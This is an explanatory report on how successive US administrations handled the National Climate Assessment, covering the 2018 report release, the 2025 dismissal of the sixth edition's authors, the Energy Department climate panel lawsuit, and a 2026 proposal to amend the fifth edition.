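The legal duty helps explain why officials released the report, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they left its wording alone. Bolton argued on practical grounds that an administration that ignores a mandate has to comply eventually and is worse off for the delay, as the Bush administration had found in 2007. Neither he nor Troye mentions advice from government lawyers. PEER, a group that represents public employees in environmental agencies, also said in 2018 that the mandate made it difficult for Trump to block the assessment. But the 1990 Act does not protect the report's wording, and an administration could have met the deadline with a softened summary.

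Public drafts may have protected the report's wording. USGCRP had opened the third draft to the public for three months while the National Academies reviewed it, and posted every comment and reply online. Anyone could compare the published findings with the earlier text. Holdren told Government Executive that the White House had concluded it would get "more grief" from altering or delaying the report than from releasing it. But he was guessing from outside, and no official has said that fear of exposure changed a decision. The drafts did not deter Levenbach, who concentrated on the summary. Koonin had pointed out a year earlier that a summary can change a reader's impression without any change to the evidence in the chapters.

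The refusal by career staff has the strongest evidence, since Burkett, McLean and the New York Times's sources all describe it. Consensus rules seem to have helped, because a rule that let NOAA hold up the report would also have let other agencies hold up NOAA's edits. The resulting deadlock would have suited an administration that was free to publish nothing. McLean recalled that after Burkett's intervention NOAA's position became "we're gonna have to let it go". The staff's refusal probably worked because the law required officials to publish something eventually, though no participant says so outright.

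Two further explanations are that officials paid too little attention and that the draft was too far advanced. Thomas Armstrong, who led the USGCRP under Obama, gave the first explanation: "Thank God they didn't know how to run a government." Judith Curry, a climate scientist who was in touch with the administration's appointees and thought it should have acted sooner, agreed that the assessment had not been a priority. According to a more recent Scientific American article, the timing of the 2018 release surprised Trump officials.

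Administration officials must have known the report was coming. The leak of volume one had made national news in August 2017, ProPublica had published the expected date of the second volume, and Pruitt had discussed the coming review on the radio. They seem to have missed the schedule and the early stages of the process, when an administration can choose authors, topics and scenarios without breaking any rule. By the summer of 2018, those choices were years old. The evidence can't separate the effect of inattention from that of the advanced draft, because officials who notice a report late will always find a draft that is hard to change.

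### Whether the timing backfired

Many commentators concluded that the Black Friday release had drawn more attention to the report. *The White House Tried to Bury a Major Climate Report*, by NRDC, an environmental group that campaigns for emissions cuts, says the plan "backfired, big time". The New York Times also thought it had backfired, because many news organisations took the timing as a sign that the report was important and covered it prominently.

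Some concrete evidence supports these impressions. Holdren noted that the report made the front pages of the New York Times and the Washington Post and led the news on CNN and the main television networks. Waldman found reporters still writing about it days later, and interviewers on the Sunday programmes asked two Republican senators, Ben Sasse and Mike Lee, to respond to it. This coverage shows that the administration failed to bury the report, if that was its aim.

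The evidence isn't enough to show that the timing helped, because none of these sources gives counts of articles, broadcasts or online searches, or compares the coverage with what a December launch would have received. A December launch would have had an audience of scientists and science journalists at the conference. Some of the coverage also came from Trump's remark that he did not believe the findings, which he could have made on any date. A proper test would compare news coverage and search traffic with those for the third edition in May 2014, allowing for the Obama White House's interest in publicising that edition.

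The administration may have limited the report's audience more by what it did afterwards than by releasing it on Black Friday. People involved told the New York Times that OSTP, the White House science office, stopped activities that might draw attention to the assessment, including periodic updates and meetings between authors and local officials in threatened places. The White House called these accounts false. Officials who spoke to the paper said the silence reduced public awareness and slowed work on the next edition, but also kept the programme out of sight of senior officials who might have interfered with it.

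### The appointments of late 2020

The administration had a chance to act early on the fifth edition. Walters had promised in her first statement that it would be more "transparent and data-driven", and by 2019 political appointees were planning to change its methods, according to a New York Times article in The New Zealand Herald. OSTP delayed the call for authors by months. When the call appeared in October 2020, appointees had removed the list of topics, and federal scientists feared that the administration meant to satisfy the law with a much narrower report. The White House said that it was still working out the chapters.

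Weeks later, after Trump had lost the election, the administration replaced the people in charge. The new appointees had different views and jobs, though reports at the time often grouped them together.

| Person | Position | View of mainstream climate science | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Kuperberg | Head of the USGCRP, from the Energy Department | Career climate scientist | The Trump White House removed him in November 2020; Biden reappointed him |
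| David Legates | NOAA appointee from September 2020; replaced Kuperberg in November | Rejects its central findings | OSTP's director removed him in January 2021 |
| Ryan Maue | NOAA chief scientist from September 2020; moved to OSTP in November with authority over the programme | Accepts human-caused warming; considers many findings alarmist | OSTP's director removed him in January 2021 |
| Betsy Weatherhead | Director of the National Climate Assessment from November 2020 | Accepts it | Biden's OSTP reassigned her in April 2021 |

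Legates was the clearest case of an attempt to change the assessment's conclusions. According to *White House fires 2 climate denialists* (Waldman, 2021), the White House personnel office recruited him to remake it. The headline's label "denialist" fits Maue poorly. Kelvin Droegemeier, the meteorologist Trump had chosen to run OSTP, picked Weatherhead, who had spent 25 years at the University of Colorado. A former colleague told Brugger (2021), in *Biden axes top Trump climate scientist*, that she had misgivings but took the job because she "didn't want this report to be terrible". The administration was therefore divided, and Weatherhead, who directed the edition from day to day, was not a sceptic.

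Legates lost his post over nine short essays, the "Climate Change Flyers", which questioned climate models and the human role in warming. One of them criticised all four published assessments. Legates had asked other sceptical scientists to write for the series, and Maue contributed. The essays appeared on an outside website with the seal of the Executive Office of the President and a claim of OSTP copyright, though Droegemeier had approved neither. According to *White House reassigns officials who published papers questioning seriousness of climate change* (2021), a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News, one contributor wrote that Legates hoped to get the essays onto the White House website by 20 January, the day Trump left office. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the group that had sued over the first assessment, called the essays preparation for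 getting the next assessment "pointed in the right direction". Droegemeier learned of the essays from reporters and removed Legates and Maue from OSTP on 12 January.

The plan failed mainly because it started too late. Legates ran the programme for about two months, and the incoming administration could replace anyone he installed. Augusta Free Press' *House Democrats urge Trump to cease efforts to undermine climate science* reports that ninety House members signed a letter of protest. Neither they nor the 1990 Act could stop the appointments. Droegemeier objected to papers that his office had not approved, and he might have left Legates in place if the essays had never appeared. If Trump had won the election, his appointees could have spent most of the edition's schedule choosing authors and topics.

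Biden's officials then removed Weatherhead as well and sent her back to the Geological Survey. OSTP declined to say why. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Norman Slam Biden for Removing Qualified Scientist Overseeing National Climate Assessment* (2021), two House Republicans, James Comer and Ralph Norman, demanded the records of the decision and called it part of a purge. Their objection has some force, because Weatherhead had publicly defended peer review and the fourth edition's conclusions while Legates was still in his post. Pielke, a former colleague of hers, blamed the assessment's design. He argued that any director appointed by one White House will look partisan to the next, and that a bipartisan group of experts should produce the report outside White House control.

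## The dismissal of the Sixth Assessment's authors in 2025

On 28 April 2025, three months into Donald Trump's second term, his administration released all of the roughly 400 people working on the sixth assessment (NCA6). It had already cancelled the contract for the staff who supported them. These actions probably did not violate the 1990 Act, because the Act does not protect authors or staff and the report was not due for another two and a half years.

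### Plans for the programme before 2025

Russell Vought, who had wanted to withhold the fourth edition in 2018, set out his plans for the assessment in Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's proposals for the next Republican president. According to CBS News' *Trump administration dismisses nearly 400 scientists*, Project 2025 argued that offices like the USGCRP had too much control and that the assessment should include "diverse viewpoints". Waldman's *Trump dismisses scientists writing the National Climate Assessment* (2025) reports that Vought urged the administration to discard all work on the edition begun under Biden. He also wanted to help pick new authors, whose report might cover how climate change "benefits" the country.

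Eos (2025) describes a harsher position, in which Vought recommended abandoning the assessment and firing scientists who had worked on earlier editions. This may refer to the 2018 discussions. The difference matters because the Act forbids officials to abandon the assessment but lets them replace its authors.

An administration could bring more diverse viewpoints into the assessment by adding authors with other views, without dismissing anyone. The argument for diverse viewpoints has some merit, since NCA5's chapter teams worked by consensus and a dissenting scientist had no assured way to get their views into the text.

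The administration first stopped a different report, the National Nature Assessment, a survey of the country's lands, waters and wildlife that Biden had ordered in 2022. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and work reportedly stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service. The programme had planned to release a draft for public comment early that year. Trump could end that report alone because only a presidential order required it. Only Congress can repeal the duty to produce the climate assessment, so officials who wanted to stop work on it had to do so without cancelling the report.

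### The contract, the staff and the email

News outlets reported on 9 April 2025 that NASA had cancelled its contract with ICF International, the consulting firm that ran the programme's day-to-day work and had supported the fourth and fifth assessments. Science News' *Losing a key U.S. climate report would hurt future disaster prep* says the five-year contract should have lasted through spring 2026. About two dozen people lost the funding for their jobs. Federal officials involved in the programme told Politico that the sixth assessment probably would not be produced without them.

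CBS News reported that the administration had fired "many federal employees" of the programme. This probably overstates the federal share, since contractors had far outnumbered federal employees in the coordinating office. Most of those who lost their jobs must have worked for the contractor ICF. They included Reid Sherman, who led the programme's work on adapting to climate change. He told Science News that outsiders would not see the importance of things like the assessment's glossary, which gave the Army Corps of Engineers and the federal disaster agency common definitions of words such as "flood" and "drought".

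The programme's deputy director of services then emailed the authors on Monday 28 April. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Authors for Forthcoming Sixth National Climate Assessment Disbanded by Trump Administration* (2025) includes the full text. The deputy director thanked the participants, told them the scope of the edition was "currently being reevaluated in accordance with" the 1990 Act, and released them all from their roles, adding that there "may be future opportunities to contribute or engage". NPR's *White House dismisses authors of major climate report* dates the email to Tuesday, but the Union of Concerned Scientists had published it on Monday.

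The recipients, mostly volunteers, had been at work for months. They included economists, tribal leaders and experts from companies and non-profit groups as well as climate scientists. Robert Kopp, a Rutgers University climate scientist who was writing about coasts, told CBS News that "the writing was on the wall" once the support staff had gone. He also said an independent version would need to raise money, because organising hundreds of unpaid authors takes a lot of time and effort. The cancelled contract therefore probably did more than the email to stop the sixth edition, since an administration can find new volunteer authors but somebody has to pay the people who coordinate them.

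### The reasons the administration gave

The only reason on record from that week is the one in the email, that officials were re-evaluating the report's scope. The White House repeated it to CBS News but did not answer NPR's questions about why it had dismissed the authors or which parts of the scope it was reconsidering. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which employed some of the authors, declined an interview request, saying it does not discuss "management matters". By June the programme's website stated that its "operations and structure" were under review.

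Some later evidence supports the administration's statement that it was reconsidering the assessment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What a Recent Court Win Reveals About the Trump Administration’s Unlawful Attacks* describes emails that the government had to release in a lawsuit. In the emails, officials recruit members of an Energy Department climate panel to critique NCA5 and propose a "reform" of the assessment process. The Union, which helped bring the lawsuit, regards this as an attempt to misrepresent the science.

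A change of scope can justify releasing some authors, but not all of them. If officials mean to drop a chapter, its volunteers should not spend another year on it, and the steering committee itself chose to include some of NCA5's chapters, such as the one on social systems and justice. But any lawful version must cover the Act's eight subjects, so it needs people who can write about farming, energy, water and health. The email did not accuse any author of bias or error, and it did not say when the re-evaluation would end.

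### Why the Act did not prevent it

The Union of Concerned Scientists warned on the day of the email that the administration might cancel the report illegally. Stopping work on it was a different matter, and the Act offered no protection at any of these points:

1. Authors: section 106 does not mention them, so dismissing them takes away nothing that the Act provides. Those from outside government also had no federal job, and so none of the legal protections that come with one.
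2. Staff: the Act does not guarantee the coordinating office any money or any number of employees. Agencies can recall the people they have lent to it.
3. The contract: this belonged to NASA, and federal contracts normally allow the government to end them for its own convenience. The text of the ICF contract isn't public, so outsiders cannot check its terms. Even if ICF had a claim, it would probably have been for money and not for the right to finish the work.
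4. Scope: beyond the eight subjects this is for officials to decide, and they can change their minds while the work is under way.
5. Timing: the Act's only deadline for the assessment is for the finished report. It has no earlier date by which officials must appoint authors or complete a draft, so an administration can comply with it for nearly four years while doing nothing.

The peer-review rules under the Information Quality Act didn't help either, because they apply only once there is a draft to review.

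*Suppressing the National Climate Assessment Is Illegal and Economically Unwise* argues that the law supports the dismissed authors. It cites the 2007 ruling against the Bush administration and adds that "the legal framework has not changed". That is true of the duty to produce a report. But the report in that case was already overdue, and the judge ordered officials to deliver it without ruling on who should write it.

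The Act did affect how the administration described its decision, because the administration could not announce a termination without admitting that it meant to break the law. The email cites the Act, mentions re-evaluation and leaves room for a later edition. Jesse Keenan, a Tulane University professor who worked on NCA5, told the New York Times that the dismissal was "as close as it gets to a termination".

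### When the next assessment is due

OSTP delivered NCA5 on 14 November 2023, so the next assessment is due by 14 November 2027, which is a Sunday.

Press reports gave several other dates. NPR reported that NCA6 was due in "late 2027", which fits the legal deadline. CBS News put the deadline at the end of 2027, which is about six weeks too late, because the Act counts from the date of the previous report. Eos reported that the programme had planned to publish by early 2028, while Science News and a senator's 2026 floor speech in the Congressional Record both gave 2028. These later dates seem to come from the programme's own timetable, since two of the people who had run NCA5 also expected NCA6 in 2028.

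Under the Biden administration, therefore, the programme was apparently planning to miss the deadline, probably by a few months. A delay of that length would have been normal for the assessment, but the plan weakens any complaint that the dismissal alone made the report late.

The dismissal made a full assessment by November 2027 very unlikely. NCA5 took 37 months from the call for authors to publication, and on 28 April 2025 less than 31 months remained. If officials had called for new authors the next day and worked at the same pace, they would have finished around the end of May 2028. They could still meet the deadline with a shorter report, a smaller team or less review, because almost all the steps that made NCA5 slow came from custom or other laws, not from the 1990 Act.

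### Whether anyone could sue before November 2027

Plaintiffs would need to show that officials had broken the law and that this had injured them. Both are difficult before the deadline.

The 2007 order relied on the courts' power to compel overdue action, but the Sixth Assessment is not yet due. Plaintiffs might argue that the administration has made the deadline impossible to meet. The government could answer that a short report would satisfy the Act and that it still has time to write one.

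They could instead challenge the dismissal itself. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn decisions that an agency hasn't adequately explained, and the administration had barely explained this one. But that law generally covers only final decisions, and the email describes a review still in progress. Government lawyers could also argue that choosing authors is internal management, which courts usually leave alone.

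Proving an injury would be at least as hard. The judge who dismissed the March 2026 suit over deleted climate webpages found that the groups had "no legal right to the information sought", according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Lawsuit Over Deleted Climate Mapping Tools Tossed* (2026). Plaintiffs in a case about the assessment could cite a statute that requires the report, but only for the President and the Congress. The judge in the 2007 case rejected the public's claim to the report for that reason.

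The programme's research plan may offer an earlier route to court. Revisions are due every three years, and the Congressional Research Service dates the latest plan to 2022, so the next was due around 2025. If officials have not published it, plaintiffs could already sue over the plan, as environmental groups did in 2006. Winning would let them comment on future research, but it wouldn't bring back the authors, and another judge might not follow the 2007 reasoning.

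Nobody seems to have sued over the dismissal itself by late 2026. Several suits have come close to the subject:

- Twenty-two young people challenged three of Trump's executive orders in May 2025, partly on the ground that the orders suppressed climate science and overrode laws that Congress had passed. A federal judge in Montana dismissed the case that October, "reluctantly" in his own word, and an appeals court also ruled against them, according to Truthdig's *Young Climate Plaintiffs Suing Trump Aren’t Giving Up, Despite Setback*.
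- Two groups won a ruling in January 2026 that the Energy Department had formed its climate panel unlawfully, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which does not require officials to keep a group they want to disband.
- The Environmental Defense Fund sued in August 2026 over the closure of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Clark (2026), in *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*, reports its argument that the administration has no authority to shut the centre. A win might encourage similar claims about the USGCRP, though the centre is a laboratory and no law sets it a deadline for a report.

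A suit would be much easier to argue after the deadline of 14 November 2027, but it might still come too late to affect this administration. In the earlier case the judge took most of a year to rule and then gave the government nine months. If plaintiffs sued the day after the deadline and their case moved at that speed, the court-ordered date would fall in spring 2029, after Trump's term ends that January.

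### What Congress has done

Congress can act before the deadline and without proving an injury. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed options for Congress, including supporting the completion of NCA6, telling the programme to halt it, and having the programme concentrate on certain aspects of global change.

The most direct response so far is a Senate resolution that Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced on 17 December 2025. The text published by the U.S. Congress calls the assessments the most comprehensive source of data on climate impacts in the country. It also condemns the termination of the sixth edition, according to congress.wiki's *Recognizing that climate change is not a hoax but sound science*. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Whitehouse Climate and Clean Air Resolutions* shows that ten senators co-sponsored the resolution.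 It went to that committee and seems to have gone no further. PolicySoup's *S. Res. 550 (119th) Bill Overview* explains that it would not have bound anyone even if the Senate had passed it.

Congress did much more to protect the underlying research. Both parties negotiated a spending law for fiscal year 2026 that rejected most of the deep cuts Trump had requested. He signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). He had proposed to eliminate NOAA's research office, but *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research* (Freedman, 2026) reports that Congress was about to give the office $634 million. The package also kept $7.25 billion for NASA's science programmes, which Trump had wanted to cut by 47%, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026).

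This money pays for research that a future assessment could review, but it didn't restore the authors or the staff. The USGCRP has no central budget, so lawmakers who want to save the assessment have no existing line item to defend. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that, under one provision, agencies may not cut more than 5% of a programme's employees or funding without congressional approval. That could protect a future contract like ICF's, though lawyers might dispute whether an interagency effort with no budget of its own counts as a programme.

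The House and Senate have since diverged. E&E News' *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts* reports that the House committee voted 32 to 28, along party lines, for a fiscal 2027 bill that cuts climate research. In the Senate, a copy of the Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) dated 12 November 2026 is still marked as a draft. The bill funds OSTP, NASA and NOAA's parent department, so it would be an obvious place to order that the assessment resume. As of late 2026, Congress does not seem to have passed any law addressing the dismissal.

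### Interference before the drafting, compared with 2018

In 2025 political appointees dismissed the Sixth Assessment's authors before any draft had reached the public. Appointees had also interfered in 2018, when they tried to change or withhold the Fourth Assessment after scientists had almost finished it. Several of the conditions that protected the Fourth Assessment were missing in 2025.

| Condition | Fourth edition, second volume, 2018 | Sixth edition, April 2025 |
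|---|---|---|
| Public draft | Online, with comments and replies | None |
| Staff | In post, and refused to make changes | Support contract cancelled before the authors left |
| Consent of other agencies | Needed to approve the text | No text to approve |
| Four-year deadline | Passed in May 2018, unless the first volume counted | More than two years away |
| Time left in the president's term | Just over two years | Almost four years |

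The appointee who wanted a softer summary in 2018 needed career scientists to rewrite it, and they could refuse. The officials who dismissed the authors in 2025 did not need that cooperation, and they had little to fear from the law in the short term. John Bolton argued in 2018 that an administration has to obey a mandate from Congress sooner or later, but that is much less persuasive when it may not have to obey until after the president has left office.

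Publicity also made less difference in 2025. Reporters had the email within hours, whereas accounts of the 2018 pressure took two to six years to emerge. If officials had altered a finding in 2018, critics could have compared the two versions and used the change to discredit the report. In 2025 there was no report for critics to discredit, and the administration did not reverse the dismissal when scientists criticised it.

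Acting early also avoided the lack of time that defeated the appointees of late 2020, who had about two months before Biden took office. But the administration still had to produce a report. *Trump Admin Hands Control of U.S. Global Change Research Program* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) reports that the administration reinstated the USGCRP under a new head in July 2026. That left 16 months before the deadline, and NCA5's authors had needed a year just to get from their third draft to publication.

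## The Energy Department's climate panel and the law on advisory committees

In the spring of 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five researchers from outside government to write a report challenging mainstream climate science. The five, known as the Climate Working Group, later criticised NCA5 and contributed to a draft plan to replace it. The Los Angeles Times reports that Wright chose them shortly after the administration dismissed the sixth edition's authors on 28 April, but released emails show that they were already at work two weeks before the dismissals.

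### The panel and its report

The fullest account of how the panel formed is in the lawsuit challenging it, Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2025). Wright asked Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute to assemble the group and phoned the members himself. They were Roy Spencer and John Christy, climate scientists from Alabama who have long worked together; Judith Curry, who runs a weather-forecasting company; Steven Koonin, who had called for a "red team" review in 2017; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. All five had argued that leading assessments overstate the harm from climate change.

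Wright wrote in the report's foreword that he wanted "clarity and balance" because media coverage often distorts the science. A government can reasonably ask critics to test a consensus, but emails quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) show that officials also had in mind the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" supports much of federal climate regulation, and the EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider it. On 19 April an Energy Department appointee told the panel that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the finding, and that the EPA wanted the document to be "DOE-branded". The Fund selected the most damaging emails but quotes them directly.

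The panel delivered its report on 27 May. The department published it on 29 July, the day the EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding, and Curry said officials had delayed it so that the two would coincide. The proposal cited the report 22 times. The panel concluded that warming seems less damaging to the economy than people commonly believe, that cutting emissions aggressively could do more harm than good, and that US policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. The members had insisted on editorial independence, and they state in the preface that no government official exercised editorial control.

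More than 85 scientists published a 459-page rebuttal. In September a separate National Academies review of the evidence concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding was accurate and "beyond scientific dispute", according to Eos. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, called the review a "blatant partisan act". The review contradicts the EPA's scientific case for rescinding the finding, but it does not settle the panel's claim about US policy, because emissions can be harmful even if one country's cuts have little measurable effect.

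### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The lawsuit was about how the department had set up and run the panel, so the judge did not have to decide whether the panel's science was right. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act because it feared that groups advising officials out of public view would promote private interests. The Act covers any committee, panel, task force "or other similar group" that an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice on any subject. A department that convened outside experts on AI risk would therefore have to follow the same rules, as federal AI advisory bodies already must.

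| Requirement | What the Act and its regulations demand | What the Energy Department did |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and charter | The agency consults the General Services Administration, announces the committee in the Federal Register and files a charter before the first meeting | It filed no charter, and the public learned of the panel when the report came out |
| Balance | Members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view, and the agency must search widely for candidates | Wright chose five people who shared a sceptical view |
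| Independence | The agency must guard against inappropriate influence by the official who appoints the members | It left the text to the members but set their task and deadlines around the EPA's plans |
| Open meetings | The agency gives at least 15 days' notice, and the public may attend and submit statements | The panel held at least 18 closed meetings |
| Public records | The agency makes drafts, minutes and working papers available without waiting for a request | It released only the report until a judge ordered more |

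The Act requires a committee's membership to be balanced partly in terms of "the functions to be performed", so the government might have argued that a panel set up to challenge a consensus needs only members who dispute it. The department did not make this argument in court, and it would still have had trouble explaining why such a panel needed to work in secret.

### The suit and the dissolution of the panel

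The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the Energy Department, the EPA and the panel in Massachusetts on 12 August 2025. They wanted the panel's records and an order to stop both agencies from using its report. Wright dissolved the panel on 3 September, the day before the government's reply was due. The government then argued that the dissolution had made the case moot. It also argued that the Act did not apply, because its regulations exempt groups "assembled to exchange facts or information" with an official.

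Judge William Young rejected the exemption in his order of 17 September. He explained that it suits loose gatherings, such as a 1970s White House programme that brought in new people every two weeks, whereas the climate panel had a fixed membership and a report to write. The panel also recommended "a more nuanced and evidence-based approach for informing climate policy", and Young wrote that calling its report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry". He relied on an earlier case in which a court applied the Act to a committee drafting an ecological assessment, even though the agency had told the committee to make no recommendations. Outside scientists who write an assessment for officials therefore cannot count on avoiding the Act by leaving out policy advice.

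Young refused to block the use of the report while the case continued. The groups had already commented on the EPA's proposal and could challenge any final rule, so he found no harm that a later ruling could not repair.

A government shutdown then paused the case for about six weeks. In December the government stopped contesting whether the Energy Department had broken the Act, so the two sides never argued in court over whether the panel was balanced. Young said that question appeared "inconsequential" after his September ruling. The government's lawyer told him "there are really no concessions that I'd like to present", but the groups wrote in *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies with Respect to the Department of Energy* (2026) that the department had "conceded" numerous violations.

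### The judgment of January 2026

In a four-page judgment on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the panel had been a federal advisory committee and that the violations were "established as a matter of law". According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he found that the government had remedied the groups' injury by releasing the records. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act.

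The groups had asked Young to go much further by voiding the panel's creation and the transfer of its report to the EPA, ordering the department to take the report off its website, and barring the panel from further government work. The Energy Department said it was pleased that he had refused to stop it from using the report or keeping it online.

Young could have ordered a broader remedy. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped an agency from using the work of an unlawful committee, and other courts have done the same since. The groups argued that without such orders agencies have little reason to obey the Act, because a committee can finish its work before anyone finds out. This argument is strong, and the climate panel is a good example of the problem. The case for the narrower remedy is that the groups' main injury was a lack of information, which disclosure repairs.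 An order to delete the report would also have removed a government document from public view, which is what critics accused the administration of doing with the assessment.

The disclosure rules for advisory committees brought out records that an ordinary records request might not have. The Freedom of Information Act often lets agencies withhold drafts and internal discussion, but courts have held that advisory committees cannot use that exemption. On 21 January Young ordered the government to release some of the records it had withheld on this ground. Two days later he told it to name the federal employees who had reviewed the panel's draft, because the public had been shut out of the process, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

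The records came too late to use in comments on the EPA's proposal. The comment period closed on 22 September 2025, three months before Young's first deadline for the records.

### The draft plan to replace the assessment

The released files include an undated draft titled *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment and Proposal to Reform the NCA Process*. It refers to an executive order of May 2025, so work on it continued after that date. Some of it reads like a finished regulation ("USGCRP hereby rejects NCA 5 and previous assessments"), but it also has blanks, notes that examples are needed, and a comment in which someone asks whether it should be a proposed rule at all. No agency adopted it, and it is separate from the formal proposal to amend NCA5 that followed in 2026.

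The draft would make these changes:

- The report would become the "National Global Change Assessment" and cover trends such as energy reserves, population and forest cover as well as climate.
- Authors could not use RCP8.5 or SSP3-7.0, a somewhat lower but still high-emissions pathway, and would consider only futures with no more than 3°C of warming above preindustrial levels.
- The report would have to cover the benefits of global change as well as the harms.
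- Some lead authors would come from a public call. Members of the federal committee would nominate others, whom the USGCRP's director would recruit with OSTP's approval.

The draft's best criticisms of NCA5 concern particular passages. For instance, NCA5 projects that mass fish die-offs in northern lakes will double by mid-century under RCP8.5, and the draft objects that the passage gives no figure for any other pathway. It makes the same objection to a projected rise of up to 25% in spending on the electricity grid by 2090. Readers can't learn from either number what is likely. The objection is stronger for the grid projection, because the pathways differ much more late in the century than at mid-century.

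The draft also criticises NCA5 for citing a federal count of disasters that cost at least $1 billion as evidence that extreme weather is doing more harm. The count is poor evidence of a trend in the weather because it rises when more people and property move into exposed places, even if the weather stays the same. The draft's complaint that NCA5 gives too little attention to benefits, such as fewer deaths from cold and the boost that carbon dioxide gives to plants, has some support in the 1990 Act, which calls for an analysis of the effects of global change and does not limit them to harms.

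Other claims go too far. The draft says NCA5 "completely fails" to identify the high uncertainty in its projections, but NCA5 uses standard terms to rate the confidence and likelihood of its main findings. The draft also says the next edition must count as a highly influential scientific assessment, but NCA5 already counted as one.

Some of the sharpest objections to the draft are in comments in its margins. The commenters are identified only by the initials TF and RS, which match Travis Fisher and Roy Spencer. TF suggested going further and finding that no previous assessment complied with the executive order. RS preferred to criticise only the last one or two, and warned that hundreds of past authors would object to the suggestion that they lacked scientific integrity. In response to the draft's claim that the assessment ignores changes other than climate, RS wrote "I'm not an expert on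 the NCAs" but thought they covered most of the changes listed. RS also thought the new name should not be a top reform, and an unsigned note objected to the word "global" in it.

RS shared the main complaint about scenarios and wanted it to come first, but also pointed out that future warming depends on how sensitive the climate is as well as on emissions. This is a serious problem for the 3°C limit, because moderate emissions could cause more than 3°C of warming if the climate proved very sensitive. The limit would stop authors from telling planners about that risk, even though other parts of the draft call for more attention to uncertainty.

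A committee of federal officials already approved NCA5's chapter leads, so the plan for choosing authors is a smaller change than it first appears. The important change is OSTP's role, which would weaken the separation from the White House that the USGCRP kept for NCA5. The draft also says leaders of the new report should have no conflicts of interest, and it objects to two NCA5 authors because of their employers, a company with a stake in carbon offsets and an environmental group. By that standard, Curry might not qualify, because the complaint says her company's clients include oil companies.

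### The panel's members and the next assessment

In May 2025 an Energy Department employee asked the panel's members whether they would like to "contribute to NCA 6". Eos reports that in December the administration asked them to write it. Curry was more cautious, telling E&E News that the panel "has been contacted about the NCA" and that she expected all five members to work on it. By then Wright had formally dissolved the panel.

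The groups cited her remarks when they asked Young to bar the panel from further government work, but officials could still have used the same people lawfully under the Act. An administration could charter a new committee that included them and scientists with other views, and open its meetings to the public. It could also hire them, because the Act does not cover groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

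## The 2026 proposal to amend the Fifth Assessment

By early July 2026 the Trump administration had revived the USGCRP under Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who disputes much of mainstream climate science. On 25 August the programme proposed to amend NCA5, almost three years after the government published it. The amendment would label the report's highest-emissions projections implausible and restrict how federal agencies use them.

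### Matthew Wielicki's appointment

*The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) broke the news on 9 July, based partly on Wielicki's social media posts. According to S&P Global, the White House confirmed the same day that it was reviving the programme. Its statement described the old USGCRP as "a vehicle for political agendas instead of sound science" and promised that the restored one would fulfil its legal mandate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Wielicki an honest scientist.

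Wielicki left the University of Alabama in 2023 over its diversity policies, and later said that speaking up about those policies and about climate was "career suicide". Eos reports that he recently called climate change an "imaginary problem". On his blog, *Irrational Fear*, he has suggested that stronger sunlight, not carbon dioxide, explains warming in some regions, and has cast doubt on the conclusions of the first two assessments. *White House appoints climate science critic to lead key climate program* (Spring and Waldvogel) quotes a post asking whether studies linking extreme weather to climate change were "just confirmation bias dressed up as science".

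Katharine Hayhoe, who wrote the fourth edition's chapter on scenarios, called Wielicki unqualified. Training in climate science matters less for a director than for an author, but a director can influence who writes the next edition and what it covers. Wielicki has already publicly rejected some of the findings those authors will have to assess.

Wielicki's supporters see his doubts as an advantage. Rotter (2026), in *Trump Admin Hires Skeptic to Run National Climate Assessment...Mann Clutches Pearls*, argues that scrutiny from someone inclined to question an assessment is "a stress test" and no threat to the science. That would be a good argument for appointing Wielicki as a reviewer, because authors would have to answer his objections in public. But as director he runs the process, so somebody else would have to test his conclusions.

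### What the amendment would change

The Federal Register notice (91 FR 54893) would mainly add caveats to NCA5 findings that rely on the pathways RCP8.5, its successor SSP5-8.5, or the older SRES A2. Olohan's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy* reports that agencies would have to attach disclaimers to projections based on these pathways and could not use them as the baseline for decisions on funding, regulation or infrastructure. The article also calls NCA5 "now retired", which is an overstatement because the proposal was still open for comment.

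Officials wrote two restrictions into the notice. In the first, they told agencies not to treat the pathways as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*. In the second, much broader restriction, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, they wrote that the pathways "are not policy relevant, and should not be used in authoritative federal work products". An Army engineer could still test a levee design against very high emissions as an extreme case under the first restriction, but apparently could not put that test in an official document under the second.

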